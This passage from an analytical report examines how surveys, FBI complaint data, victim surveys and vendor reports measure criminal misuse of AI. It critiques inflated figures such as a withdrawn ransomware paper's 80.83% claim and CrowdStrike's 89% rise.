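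However, practitioners may not hear about some incidents. In a nationally representative survey for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American civil liberties group, covering the 2023–24 school year, 29% of teachers knew of a deepfake depicting someone associated with their school, compared with 40% of students (Langreo, 2024, *Students Are Sharing Sexually Explicit ‘Deepfakes.’ Are Schools Prepared?*). EdCal's *Survey deepfake images more common than educators think* attributes teachers' lack of awareness to incidents not coming to the attention of authority figures. Teachers can therefore overcount notorious incidents and miss others completely.

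Two other English surveys produced lower figures than Teacher Tapp's. The Christian Institute's *One in six UK adults report seeing deepfake porn* cites a poll of 4,300 secondary teachers for the Guardian, in which around one in ten were aware of pupils making sexually explicit deepfake videos. The charity Hope for Justice reported that 11% of secondary teachers in a survey for the Association of School and College Leaders had noticed problems with deepfake images or audio.

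The three results do not show that the problem has doubled, because the survey questions differed. The Guardian's poll covered videos in the last academic year, and the school leaders' survey covered social media problems since September. Teacher Tapp's question covered both images and videos, and Schools Week mentions no time limit. A broader question about a longer period would produce a higher figure even if nothing had changed.

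A time limit helps only if people remember dates correctly. Respondents often recall a striking event, such as a pupil's first deepfake of a classmate, as more recent than it was, an error that survey researchers call telescoping. If teachers who are asked about the last 12 months include everything from the last 15, and incidents occur at a steady rate, the count will be 25% too high.

### Who answers, and who is selling

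People who have had a problem are more likely to answer a questionnaire about it. Suppose that 20% of head teachers have dealt with a deepfake, and that 10% of them reply to a survey about deepfakes, compared with 5% of other heads. A third of the replies will then come from heads who have dealt with one. Sending 100,000 invitations instead of 1,000 would reduce the random error in this estimate but not the bias.

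Many surveys of practitioners also come from companies that sell a remedy. Cognyte, which sells investigation technology to police forces, published one called the *2025 Law Enforcement Outlook*. Its public summary reports that police warn generative AI is "significantly boosting the scale and speed" of crime. The summary describes the respondents as "leading law enforcement agencies", but does not say how many there were, how Cognyte chose them or what it asked. An agency could agree with the warning whether it had handled many AI cases, handled one, or only read about AI in the news.

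The summary then turns to agencies' difficulties in extracting insights from digital data, the kind of problem that Cognyte's products address. The answers may still be true, but a seller's interest usually affects whom it surveys, what it asks and which answers it publicises. The summary gives no sample size or questionnaire, so readers can't check those choices.

Even vendor surveys with large samples may define AI misuse loosely. Keeper Security, a cybersecurity software company, surveyed more than 1,400 education leaders in the UK and the US. Its 41% figure for schools that had suffered AI-related cyber incidents includes phishing campaigns and misinformation, according to BetaNews' *41 percent of schools suffer AI-related cyber incidents*. Some respondents who blamed AI for a phishing email were presumably guessing. The survey's figure for harmful AI content, such as student-made deepfakes,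 was nearly 30%. Route Fifty's *AI has hit schools 'like a ton of bricks,' report says* (2025) reported both figures and told readers what Keeper sells.

In September 2026, the safeguarding company Aidos reported that 49% of 500 UK head teachers had dealt with an incident in which someone misused or manipulated pupils' images, or used them for blackmail. Schools Week's *Heads ask for more help on how to conquer misuse* (2026) reported this result alongside a case in which criminals had turned photographs from a school's website into AI-generated abuse material. But the question was not limited to incidents involving AI, sexual images or criminals, so a head could answer yes because a pupil had drawn on a classmate's photograph and posted it.

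Four months earlier, nearly a quarter of 250 teachers in another survey said their school had already been affected, according to The Independent's *UK schools blackmailed with sexualised AI deepfakes of pupils, experts warn* (2026). The two surveys asked different people different questions, so their results don't show a doubling over one summer.

Outside funding alone is a poor reason to dismiss a study. The Stanford interviews also had outside funding, from Safe Online. But the Stanford team published a breakdown of its interviewees and admitted that the interviewees disagreed, so readers can judge the conclusion.

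### Counting cases instead of opinions

The strongest known design for this kind of survey comes from the University of New Hampshire's Crimes against Children Research Center. Its National Juvenile Online Victimization (N-JOV) studies aim to estimate how many arrests American police make each year for sexual crimes against children that involve the internet or other technology.

The researchers begin with a list of the country's law enforcement agencies and divide it into groups, or strata, according to how specialised the agencies are. They include every specialist unit, since these handle the most cases, and take random samples of the rest. They send each selected agency a questionnaire to find out whether it made any relevant arrests in a particular year and, if so, to get a list of the cases. They then telephone the investigator who handled each case and ask detailed questions about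 it. If an agency has many cases, they ask about a random selection.

Finally, the researchers weight the answers to estimate national totals. Suppose they sample one in ten ordinary police departments, and half of those reply. Each department that replies then represents 20 departments. If one of them lists 40 cases and the researchers ask about ten chosen at random, each of the ten represents four cases. Each interview about a case from this department would therefore represent 20 × 4 = 80 cases nationally.

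This method avoids most of the problems described above. It counts cases in a fixed year, so one busy officer's answer does not dominate the result. Researchers have the case references, so they can remove duplicates. The person describing the technology has worked on the case, and agencies with no cases are still included if they return the form.

*The First National Juvenile Online Victimization Incidence Study (N-JOV-1)* covered arrests between July 2000 and June 2001. Of the agencies surveyed, 88% replied, 383 of them reported 1,723 arrests, and the researchers completed 612 interviews. They could then calculate a national total with a 95% confidence range. The Crimes against Children Research Center's *National Juvenile Online Victimization Study (N-JOV)* gives estimates of 2,577 arrests for 2000, 7,010 for 2006 and 8,144 for 2009. These are estimates of arrests, not of crimes, most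 of which the police never learn about.

The fourth study, *Trends in Arrests and Investigative Techniques of Technology-Facilitated Child Sexual Exploitation Crimes* (Mitchell, 2025), shows how easily the method can fail. It describes an attempt to repeat the exercise for 2019. The sample contained all 61 of the country's specialist task forces on internet crimes against children, a third of the agencies affiliated with them, and a tenth of all other agencies. After repeated mailings, a shortened form, telephone calls and public records requests, 1,397 of the 2,561 eligible agencies (55%) had replied. The FBI and the other federal agencies did not take part.

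A total of 197 agencies had relevant cases but could not say how many. Their record systems often had no way to search for crimes involving technology. Among agencies that described how they looked for cases, 29% relied at least partly on memory and 20% searched by hand. Some agencies had changed their systems since 2019 and could no longer access the old files.

The researchers also had trouble with the interviews. They wanted to examine 6,242 cases but obtained usable information on 1,412, half of it from interviews and half from police reports, and they kept the 1,155 with the most complete answers. Many investigators had left or did not reply. The team sometimes gave up on random selection and used whichever cases had an investigator willing to talk.

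Each of these failures undermines a step in the weighting. The agencies that replied can't safely be assumed to represent those that didn't, a case chosen because the officer was free can't represent the others on the list, and an unknown number of cases can't be used in the calculation. The team and its statisticians decided not to publish national estimates. Mitchell warns that agencies reporting no cases may have failed to find them, and that memorable cases may be over-represented.

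By a rough calculation, about 860 agencies, or 34% of the eligible sample, reported at least one case. If every agency that failed to reply also had one, the figure would be 79%. It could be even higher if some agencies that reported no cases did in fact have them.

None of the four rounds (2000–01, 2006, 2009 and 2019) measures AI-generated material in its current form, and Mitchell lists AI capability among the technological advances since 2019. A new round could add questions about AI, but it would need a great many cases to estimate their share precisely. If 12 cases out of 1,155 involved AI, the estimated share would be about 1%, with a 95% range from roughly 0.5% to 1.8% even under simple random sampling. Finding the cases would be a bigger obstacle, because police forces that cannot search their files for crimes involving the internet are unlikely to be able to search them for AI.

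### A school survey that asks for numbers

Surveys that ask practitioners such as teachers, fraud examiners or domestic-abuse workers to count their AI cases are hard to find. The closest equivalent from 2025 or 2026 is the Department for Education's *School and college voice*, which asks English schools for counts of other incidents. It selects teachers and school leaders at random from the official census of school staff, and its December 2025 wave included 458 secondary school leaders.

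The survey asked leaders whether their school had dealt with sexual violence or harassment between pupils since September, and 59% of secondary leaders who agreed to answer said yes. It then asked these leaders how many incidents there had been, which allows an estimate of the average that a yes-or-no question could not provide. Twenty-six per cent said one or two, 28% said three to five, and 6% said more than five. Taking the middle of each band gives an average of about 3.4 incidents for the schools that provided a number, or about two per secondary school if the schools that did not answer yes had none.

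The estimate also depends on the assumption that leaders who gave no number are like those who did. 32% of leaders did not know how many incidents there had been, and 9% preferred not to say. Refusals were more common for knife crime, where 45% of secondary leaders whose schools were dealing with it declined to give a number. For the schools that gave one, the department combined the answers with official pupil numbers and calculated a rate of 1.21 current incidents per thousand pupils.

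The department's definition of sexual harassment includes online conduct, such as sharing unwanted explicit content, but its published counts do not separate images that pupils made with AI. One more survey question would allow these to be counted separately. Because leaders would answer for their whole school over a stated period, this would avoid most of the double counting in the teacher polls, but it would still miss any incidents that pupils kept from staff.

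## Complaint and caseload counts, and the cases that never reach them

Some organisations can count cases without asking practitioners, because victims report to them directly. The largest example for AI misuse is the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). Its *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) is the first with a section on AI, and it is the original source of the figures given earlier: 22,364 complaints that refer to AI (2.2% of all complaints) and $893 million in losses (4.3% of all losses).

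### How a complaint comes to count as AI-related

A victim fills in a form on the IC3 website. Analysts review complaints "as appropriate", give each a single crime type, such as extortion or investment fraud, and adjust the stated loss. They can then add descriptors, which label the tool or medium involved. The descriptor "AI Related" means that the complaint refers to artificial intelligence, and its definition does not require anyone to establish that an offender used AI.

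A complaint may refer to AI because the victim saw an obvious deepfake or merely suspected one. AI may also have been part of the sales pitch. Fraudsters often advertise trading "bots" that supposedly use AI to beat the market, and a victim who describes such a bot has referred to AI even if the bot never existed. Investment fraud accounts for 71% of the losses in AI-related complaints, compared with 41% of all losses, and at least a third of AI-related complaints involve cryptocurrency, compared with 18% of all complaints. These figures are consistent with many complaints about such bots, but deepfake advertisements for cryptocurrency schemes would produce the same pattern.

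The shares also vary a lot by crime type:

| Crime type | All complaints | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | 4,356 | 6.0% | 7.3% |
| Harassment or stalking | 21,557 | 763 | 3.5% | 5.2% |
| Employment fraud | 24,688 | 691 | 2.8% | 3.5% |
| Romance and confidence fraud | 23,159 | 626 | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Copyright and counterfeiting | 2,386 | 63 | 2.6% | 37.9% |
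| Extortion | 89,129 | 1,764 | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | 135 | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | 803 | 0.4% | 4.8% |

Phishing has the lowest share of complaints in the table, although a deceptive email is one of the easiest things to write with a chatbot. The recipient has no way of seeing that a chatbot wrote it, but someone who lost money to a celebrity deepfake or an "AI trading bot" can hardly describe what happened without mentioning AI. The ranking probably depends more on which crimes give victims a reason to mention AI than on which crimes offenders use it for.

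The copyright row is also odd because just 63 complaints account for $10.1 million, more than a third of all losses in that category. Some of them may come from people accusing an AI company of copying their work, rather than reporting a criminal who used AI.

The figures also don't add up. The FBI states that each complaint has only one crime type, and that the AI descriptor becomes available only after someone has selected that crime type. The AI-related complaints listed by crime type should therefore total 22,364, but they total 13,496. The equivalent list for all complaints is also about 240,000 short. Among complaints with a listed crime type, the AI share is 1.8%. Complaints involving both AI and cryptocurrency number 7,623 in one table and 8,712 in another. The FBI warns that its statistics may change and that some people file more than once. The counts support an AI share of about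 2%, but not a more precise figure.

### Is the count a floor?

Most commentators treat these figures as a minimum. SecureWorld's *FBI: AI-Enabled Fraud Topped $893M in 2025* (2026), an article on a cybersecurity news site, calls the losses "a floor, not a ceiling". The argument is that the true number of cases must be higher because many victims never complain, and many who do cannot tell that the offender used AI.

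Strong evidence shows that many victims never complain. According to the Office of Justice Programs' *Financial Fraud in the United States, 2017*, about 14% of the victims in a national survey had reported the fraud to the police. Some victims do not know they have anything to report. In 2025 the FBI contacted 3,780 people who were losing money to cryptocurrency investment fraud, and 78% did not know they were being defrauded. Some of those people would presumably have found out later, when they tried to withdraw their money.

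It is also plausible that victims can't recognise AI, but the FBI's argument for this is weak. Investment complaints with a reported link to AI involved $632 million in losses, compared with more than $8 billion for all investment scams, and the FBI concludes from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. SecureWorld repeats the comparison. The gap would look the same if victims always recognised AI and fraudsters used it in only a small minority of cases.

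A better reason is that most fraud involves no contact between victim and offender. According to the Office for National Statistics, this was true of 79% of fraud incidents in the Crime Survey for England and Wales for the year to March 2025. If a criminal uses AI to help steal card details from a shop's database, the cardholder sees no message and hears no voice that they could recognise as AI-generated.

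Even if both premises are true, the conclusion needs another one, which is that false attributions are fewer than missed cases. If q is the fraction of records that are correct, the earlier formula for the number of real cases becomes:

N = (q × R) / (r × d)

The real total N is larger than the count R whenever q, the fraction of records that are correct, is larger than the capture rate, r × d.

The FBI count passes this test comfortably. If 14% of victims complain and all of them recognise that AI was used, the capture rate is 14%, and the count is a floor unless more than 86% of the records are wrong. If only half of them recognise it, more than 93% would have to be wrong. The loose definition of "AI Related" probably leads to many false attributions, but that many would be surprising.

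The argument can fail where the capture rate is high. If software automatically reports every suspicious file, few real cases are missed, and false attributions can easily outnumber the missed cases. One count of AI-related reports to the US tipline for online child abuse proved too high.

The loss total is a less reliable minimum than the case count, because a few complaints account for so much of the money. One mistaken record of a $10 million loss adds as much to the total as 250 average AI-related complaints. The $893 million is also everything victims lost in complaints that mention AI, so the amount they lost because of AI would be smaller if some of the frauds would have worked without it.

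The 2.2% share cannot be treated as a floor, because victims who never complain are missing from both the numerator and the denominator. If victims of AI misuse complain as often as other victims, underreporting does not change the share. The share falls when victims fail to recognize that AI was used and rises when they wrongly attribute a case to AI.

It is quite possible for the FBI's count of AI cases to be too low and its percentage too high. Suppose that offenders used AI in only 1% of the cases behind the million complaints, or about 10,000, and that victims recognised it in 30% of those. The FBI would then have about 3,000 correct records. If 1.9% of the other complainants mentioned AI mistakenly or for an unrelated reason, they would add about 19,000 incorrect ones. The total of 22,000 would be 2.2% of complaints, more than double the true share. But if 14% of victims complain, the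 10,000 real cases among the complaints would imply about 72,000 in the country, more than three times the number recorded.

### How far above the floor?

A floor can be far below the real total. Suppose that a fifth of the FBI's AI-related records are wrong and about 17,900 are correct. If a fifth of victims complain (r = 0.2) and 70% of those recognise the AI (d = 0.7), there were about 128,000 real cases. If a tenth complain and 30% of those recognise it, there were about 596,000. These values are only illustrative, but the FBI's data doesn't rule out either pair.

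Estimates of r alone vary widely. The Consumer Federation of America's *The Scam Economy* (2026) collects several, including a 2018 estimate by the then head of IC3 and surveys by the Pew Research Center, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and IPX1031, a company that handles property exchanges. The last column below applies each rate to the $893 million.

| Source of the estimate | Reports to whom | Reporting rate | Multiplier | Implied AI-related losses |
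|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPX1031, 2024 | "Relevant authorities" | 43% | 2.3 | $2.1 billion |
| Pew, 2025 | Law enforcement | 26% | 3.8 | $3.4 billion |
| National fraud survey, 2017 | Police | 14% | 7.1 | $6.3 billion |
| Head of IC3, 2018 | IC3 | 10–12% | 8.3–10 | $7.4–8.9 billion |
| FTC survey research, 2017 data | Government agencies | 2.6% | 38 | $34 billion |

The rates differ partly because the surveys asked about different things. A call to the bank may count as reporting in the IPX1031 survey but not in the national fraud survey. Pew asked only people who had lost money, and they have more reason to go to the police than people who lost nothing.

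In a July update, the Consumer Federation of America chose a multiplier of 7.1, which it calls conservative, and estimated the true cost of AI-enabled crime at $6.3 billion. But the calculation assumes that every victim who complained recognised any AI used against them, that none reported AI by mistake, and that victims of AI misuse report as often as fraud victims interviewed in 2017, five years before ChatGPT was released.

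It also assumes that the share of money reported is the same as the share of incidents reported. The Consumer Federation of America acknowledges that people may be more likely to report large losses, and defends the assumption in an appendix. If people do report large losses more often, the estimate can be far too high. In a hypothetical group of 100 victims, 90 lose $100 each and 10 lose $50,000 each. A tenth of the first group and half of the second complain. This produces 14 complaints, a reporting rate of 14%, but those complaints cover 49% of the money. Multiplying the reported losses by 7.1 would give about $1.8 million, when the victims lost $509,000.

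Of the fraud incidents in the English and Welsh survey that involved a loss, 70% cost the victim less than £250 and only 1% cost £10,000 or more, according to the Office for National Statistics. The average loss per complaint to the FBI's IC3 was $20,699. The countries and types of crime differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that small losses are heavily under-represented in IC3 complaints.

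Americans aged 60 and over reported losing about $2.4 billion to fraud in 2024, but the FTC estimated the real amount at between $10.1 billion and $81.5 billion, depending on the method (according to Fox Business' *Older Americans lost up to $81.5B in the past year*). The top of that range is eight times the bottom, and it covers all fraud. Estimating the share that involved AI would also require deciding which frauds used it.

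The Consumer Federation of America's press release *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) wrongly says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion" to the national total. Those losses were already in the $148 billion, because the AI descriptor marks complaints that IC3 had already counted under categories such as investment fraud and extortion.

### Who is missing, and what their absence does

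Complaint and caseload counts are lower when victims are missing from them. Some kinds of victim are more likely to be missing than others, so the recorded cases also give a distorted picture of who is harmed and how.

The FBI writes that shame, fear and confusion often stop victims of sextortion (blackmail with sexual images) from asking for help. Shame probably has a much weaker effect on victims of ordinary fraud, who reported shame, embarrassment or self-blame in 13% of incidents in the English and Welsh survey. Complaint data are therefore likely to understate sexual and romantic crimes relative to crimes such as card fraud. If offenders use AI more in the crimes that embarrass people, the data will also understate the share of crimes that involve AI.

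Companies have a different reason not to report, since news of a successful fraud can drive customers away. They also tend to lose more per case, so their missing reports lower the recorded losses much more than the number of recorded cases. In business email compromise, someone impersonates an executive or supplier to obtain a payment. IC3 recorded 135 AI-related complaints of this fraud, involving $30.3 million. Adding a single unreported case the size of the Arup fraud, which cost $25.6 million, would nearly double that amount. Loss figures for firms can mean very little. IC3 received 16 AI-related ransomware complaints with total losses of $0, but the FBI warns that some organisations report no loss amount, while others go directly to its field offices and never appear in the data.

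Children are unlikely to file a complaint with a federal agency, particularly about a classmate. IC3 received 13,168 complaints from people aged 17 or under in 2025, of which 355 referred to AI. Extortion was by far the most common crime type among the 13,168, with 5,151 complaints, but this is weak evidence of what most often happens to children. A demand for money from a stranger looks like a crime to report to the FBI, whereas a fake nude circulating in a class chat may look like a matter for the school, or for nobody. The complaints will therefore overstate the share of AI misuse against children that is committed by strangers.

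Failed attempts also go missing from the counts, because someone who hangs up on a cloned voice has lost nothing and may soon forget the call. Their absence makes AI-enabled fraud look more successful and more expensive than it is. The average loss in AI-related complaints is roughly $40,000, but that figure covers only people who thought the matter serious enough to report. The average across everyone whom fraudsters tried to deceive with AI must be far lower.

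Victims who never learn of the crime have the opposite effect, because the best deceptions are the least likely to be discovered. When victims do notice AI, it is often because they noticed something wrong with it. An investigator who works from complaints will therefore see a disproportionate share of clumsy fakes and may underestimate criminals' tools.

Older people may be less likely to mention AI. It features in 1.6% of complaints from people aged 60 and over, compared with 2.7% of those from people under 18. This may be because fraudsters use AI less against older victims or because older victims are less likely to suspect it, but the complaints don't show which.

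### Asking the victims

Victim surveys avoid the problem of non-reporting by asking a sample of the whole population what has happened to them. For fraud in general, their estimates are far higher than the number of cases the authorities record. The Office for National Statistics (2026) estimated 4.5 million incidents of fraud in the survey for England and Wales for the year to June 2026. Report Fraud, the national reporting service, received 348,944 reports directly in the same period, or about one for every 13 incidents.

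The comparison isn't exact, because the survey leaves out crimes against businesses and against people who don't live in private households. Banks and other firms also pass on cases of their own. UK Finance, an industry body, referred about a million reports, 79% more than the year before, mainly because it engaged more with its members. The Office for National Statistics advises against using recorded fraud to measure the level of crime or its trend.

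Victims of unreported fraud have often already got their money back. According to the earlier bulletin on the year to March 2025, victims were fully reimbursed in 85% of the bank and credit account frauds that involved a loss, and someone who has been reimbursed has little reason to report the fraud to the police. This is another reason to doubt that unreported cases resemble reported ones.

Surveys of young people can also reveal sexual deepfakes that no adult has recorded. In the surveys described earlier, more American students than teachers knew of a deepfake (of any kind) at their school, and at least one in 25 young Australians had been a victim of AI-related sexual abuse or had a close friend who had. IC3 recorded 214 AI-related complaints about crimes against children in 2025. If only one in 1,000 of America's 54 million schoolchildren had been a victim that year, there would have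 been 54,000 victims, about 250 for each complaint. The Australian and American figures cover different places, periods and acts, so dividing one by the other would not give a reporting rate. But IC3's count of 214 is not evidence that the problem is small.

Surveys have a serious weakness of their own, because a small share of false answers can greatly inflate the estimate of a rare event. Suppose researchers ask 10,000 teenagers whether anyone has made a sexual deepfake of them. If 0.5% are victims and all of them say yes, the survey records 50 true reports. If 1% of the rest also say yes, perhaps because they misread the question, counted a crude face swap, believed a false rumour or answered as a joke, that adds about 100 false reports. The survey would then show a prevalence of 1.5%, three times the real figure, and about two thirds of the apparent victims would not be victims. A larger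 sample would not change that proportion.

Real victims may also say no. The Consumer Federation of America cites a review by the Stanford Center on Longevity, which found that many people conceal or forget their experience of fraud, with error rates as high as 78%. If 78% of the 50 deepfake victims denied it, only 11 of about 110 positive answers would be true, and the reported prevalence would be 1.1%, still about twice the true rate. The same errors would make the survey underestimate a common crime. If 20% of people were victims, it would find only 5.2%. Surveys with these error rates could therefore badly distort a comparison between a rare harm, such as sexual deepfakes, and a common one, such as ordinary online harassment.

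Differences between surveys of fraud in the United States suggest how large such problems can be. The national survey for 2017, which covered 51,200 adults, found that 1.25% had been victims of financial fraud. IPX1031's survey for 2024 found that 30% of Americans had been victimised in the past year. Fraud has certainly grown, but a 24-fold rise in seven years is unlikely. Most of the gap must come from how the surveys defined fraud, chose respondents and checked their answers.

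Researchers can reduce false positives by asking what happened, when, and how the respondent found out, and excluding answers that do not describe the harm in question. For a sexual deepfake, they would also need to ask why the respondent thinks AI was involved. These questions work better in an interview than in a quick online poll, but the topic makes it difficult to interview teenagers.

Survey errors also affect estimates based on complaint counts. People who mistakenly say they were defrauded will not usually have gone to the police. If half the apparent victims in a survey were mistaken and had made no report, the true reporting rate would be 28% rather than the measured 14%, and the multiplier would fall from 7.1 to about 3.6.

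### Caseload shares from other logs

The FBI's 2% share can be checked against other organisations' files. City of London Police found 956 reports in 2025–26 in which victims identified AI as a factor. Report Fraud received 348,944 direct reports in the year to June 2026, which overlaps with the police figure's period by nine months. The 956 reports equal about 0.3% of that total, roughly an eighth of the FBI's share.

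The eightfold difference between the FBI's figure and the British one probably arises because the two agencies count different things. The FBI includes any complaint that refers to AI and covers crimes such as harassment as well as fraud, whereas the British figure includes only frauds in which the victim named AI as a factor. British fraudsters are unlikely to use AI only an eighth as often as those who target Americans, especially since many scams operate across borders. Since a change of definition alone could account for much of an eightfold difference, a smaller difference between two agencies' figures may not reflect a real difference in AI misuse.

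Helplines see a different selection of cases. People contact the UK's Revenge Porn Helpline largely for help with intimate images that others have shared or threatened to share, and very few of them also go to the police. The share of cases involving AI can therefore differ greatly between a helpline and the police, even if both classify every case correctly. The helpline's share is likely to be too high if people seek help more readily for a fake that is spreading online than for a real photograph they feel guilty about having taken, and too low if they regard a fake as less serious.

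Fact-checkers also publish logs that can be used to calculate the share of their cases involving AI. These cases don't depend on victims coming forward, but staff choose which claims to check, and a striking AI-generated video is an attractive choice. If 2% of the false posts in circulation contained AI-generated material, and fact-checkers were three times as likely to examine one of these as any other false post, AI would feature in about 6% of their articles. If they then lost interest as such videos became routine, that share could fall even while the number of videos grew.

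## Deciding whether AI was used in a case

Any figure for the share of cases involving AI depends on somebody deciding which cases those are. People use at least three standards to decide, and studies often mix them. Suppose a gang carries out 100 attacks in a year. In ten of them it has a chatbot translate the ransom note, and in two of those ten the victim pays only because the note is so well written.

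| Standard | What it requires | Attacks counted |
|---|---|---|
| Known user | The offender uses AI for something, not necessarily in this case | 100 |
| Use in the case | The offender used AI in this case | 10 |
| Difference made | Without AI, this crime would have failed, done less harm or never happened | 2 |

The definition of AI misuse given at the start requires that AI was used in the case, whether or not it made a difference. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) describes LAMEHUG, malware that a Russian state-linked group used against Ukrainian government bodies. The program sends prewritten prompts to a language model to get commands for collecting documents. Those prompts are in the code, which shows that the attackers used AI. But CrowdStrike found that LAMEHUG was not meaningfully more effective or sophisticated than traditional malware, so the case meets the standard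 of use but probably not the standard of difference.

Few cases leave such clear traces. In the rest, investigators can prove that AI was used from a chatbot's logs, a confession or files on the offender's computer, but they often have none of these. Proving that AI made a difference is harder still, because investigators must work out what the offender would have done without it. A single checkbox, such as "Generative AI" on reports to the US tipline for online child abuse, does not record which standard the person ticking it applied.

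### The withdrawn ransomware paper

The known-user standard is the easiest to apply, and it can produce very high counts. In April 2025, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race* (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025) attributed 2,272 of 2,811 ransomware events, or 80.83%, to "AI-enabled Threat Actors". Ransomware is malicious software that locks or steals a victim's files so that criminals can demand payment. The paper's summary restated this figure as a claim that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks". Two of its four authors worked at the MIT Sloan School of Management and two at Safe Security, a company that sells cyber-risk software.

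The 2,272 events are exactly the sum of the attacks listed for eight criminal groups, so every attack by each group counted as involving AI. LockBit accounted for 815 of them. If one LockBit member had once asked a chatbot for help with a script, all 815 would have counted.

The denominator is also odd, because the 2,811 events equal the total 2024 attacks by the ten groups in another of the paper's tables, which lists the same eight plus Play (340 attacks) and Medusa (199). The 80.83% therefore appears to be the eight groups' share of attacks by those ten groups, not of all ransomware attacks. That table's heading describes all ten groups as "AI associated", and counting all ten would have made the share 100%.

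The evidence that the eight groups used AI was also uneven. For LockBit, the list of groups cites only a general advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency. For Akira, it cites an article about the AI-driven attacks the group was "poised" to launch in 2025, although the 314 attacks the list counts took place in 2024. The evidence is stronger for FunkSec, because CrowdStrike found that the group's ransomware, FunkLocker, has encryption flaws specific to templates from WormGPT, an AI model without safeguards. But FunkSec carried out only 74 of the 2,811 attacks (2.6%).

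Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher who works on incident response, called the paper "absolutely ridiculous", according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*. Beaumont said the paper gave no evidence for describing almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that the description was untrue of many groups Beaumont monitors. Pixel Envy's *MIT Sloan Quietly Shelves A.I. Ransomware Study* also quotes Beaumont as saying that incident responders keep finding that attackers get in the same ways, such as through stolen passwords and unpatched devices.

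Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware outbreak in 2017, objected to the method. According to Hutchins, "used AI" in effect meant that a group was known to use AI for anything, and the paper never explained the basis for even that claim. Hutchins had tracked many of the groups professionally and said they did not use AI. Some had disbanded before 2023, one before the release of the first GPT model. The paper also gives WannaCry as an example of an "AI-powered" attack.

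The critics were right that the paper did not support its number. Their own claim that the groups did not use AI is harder to establish. An incident responder can usually find out that intruders used a stolen password, but not whether a chatbot wrote the script they ran afterwards. CrowdStrike reports that the group behind Akira, which it calls PUNK SPIDER, has used scripts generated by Google's Gemini to extract passwords from backup software. So at least one of the eight groups has used AI in some attacks, though this doesn't justify counting all of Akira's attacks as AI-assisted.

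MIT Sloan took the paper down in late 2025 and posted a note saying it was being updated. Siegel told reporters that its main points were that AI use in ransomware attacks is increasing and that "we should find a way to measure it". According to Techzine, MIT Sloan also gave the accompanying blog post a more neutral title. By then other sites had repeated the claim. Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that 80.83% of the attacks "were powered by artificial intelligence". TechRadar published both the claim and the later debunking, and Pixel Envy points out that neither article linked to the other.

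### CrowdStrike's 89%

CrowdStrike's report says that attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries" rose 89% between 2024 and 2025. Its chapter on AI does not define the term, but judging by the figures, the report seems to use the same known-user standard.

A chart in the chapter shows how much incidents increased for four groups that use AI, and one of the increases is 134%. Elsewhere the report states that PUNK SPIDER, one of the four, carried out 198 intrusions in 2025, also up 134%. That count includes all of the group's intrusions that CrowdStrike observed, with or without AI. Another increase in the chart, 109%, fits a North Korean group whose total activity more than doubled. The matches could be coincidences, but more likely the chart counts all of these groups' activity.

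If so, the 89% does not measure growth in the use of AI. If a group used AI in ten of its 100 attacks in 2024 and ten of its 189 attacks in 2025, attacks by that AI-enabled adversary would rise 89% even though the number of attacks using AI stayed the same. The figure also does not show that AI caused the growth. Investigators have more chances to catch a busy group using AI, so groups that are expanding for any reason are more likely to be on the list.

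The distinction between AI-enabled attackers and AI-enabled attacks was lost on the day of publication. The subheading of CrowdStrike's (2026) press release began "AI-enabled attacks surge 89%", and Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* then reported that the number of AI-enabled attacks had nearly doubled.

### How 31% of breaches came to involve AI

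A sound count that has nothing to do with AI can also turn into a statistic about AI. Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) examined more than 22,000 confirmed breaches, meaning incidents in which data reached someone unauthorised. Its analysis of how intruders first got in excluded breaches caused by mistakes or by insiders abusing their access. Of the remaining 19,905, 31% began with intruders exploiting a software vulnerability and 13% with stolen credentials.

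Criminals were exploiting vulnerabilities decades before language models existed, and the 31% does not depend on whether they used AI. Verizon presents its findings on AI separately, partly from a joint analysis with Anthropic. One finding is that the median offender in the data had researched or used AI help with 15 known attack techniques. The summary of these findings does not estimate what share of breaches involved AI.

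The change began in Verizon's own press release, *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026), which says that 31% of breaches start with vulnerability exploitation "in an AI world". The phrase adds nothing to the count, but it could lead readers to connect the count with AI. The same day, Shepardson wrote in a Reuters story, *AI-related data breaches surpass stolen credentials in cyber incidents, Verizon report says* (2026), that "AI-detected vulnerabilities" had overtaken stolen credentials. The headline of Hackread's *Verizon DBIR* went further, claiming that AI had helped hackers exploit vulnerabilities in 31% of recent breaches, but the article did not support this. Three days after Verizon published the report, Thailand's national computer emergency team repeated the claim in *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks*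 (2026), citing Hackread.

Another version of the Reuters story, *AI-related data breaches surging, Verizon report says*, correctly describes the 31% as breaches that started with vulnerability exploitation, but still has "AI-related" in the headline. Healthcare Innovation's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Exploitation Now Leading Cause of Data Breaches, Verizon Report Finds* also links the breaches to AI in its title.

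AI probably helped with some of these break-ins. Verizon says offenders are using it to exploit known flaws within hours instead of months. But the true share could be almost any part of the 31%, and AI may also have been used in breaches that began in other ways. There is a second error on Verizon's own web page for the report, which lists the 15 techniques as "15%".

Siegel and colleagues made a similar mistake with phishing, the use of deceptive messages to steal passwords or money. They state that AI-generated phishing emails have risen by more than 1,000% since 2022. Their source is a press release whose web address contains the figure they appear to have used, a 1,265% increase since the launch of ChatGPT, but that figure is for all phishing emails, not just AI-generated ones.

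### How well people recognise AI's work

Even an investigator who asks only whether the offender used AI has to recognise what AI produced. Two rates describe how well they do this. Sensitivity is the share of AI cases they flag as AI, and specificity is the share of other cases they leave unflagged. In the model introduced earlier, low sensitivity reduces d, the chance that a practitioner records AI's role, and low specificity adds to F, the number of false attributions.

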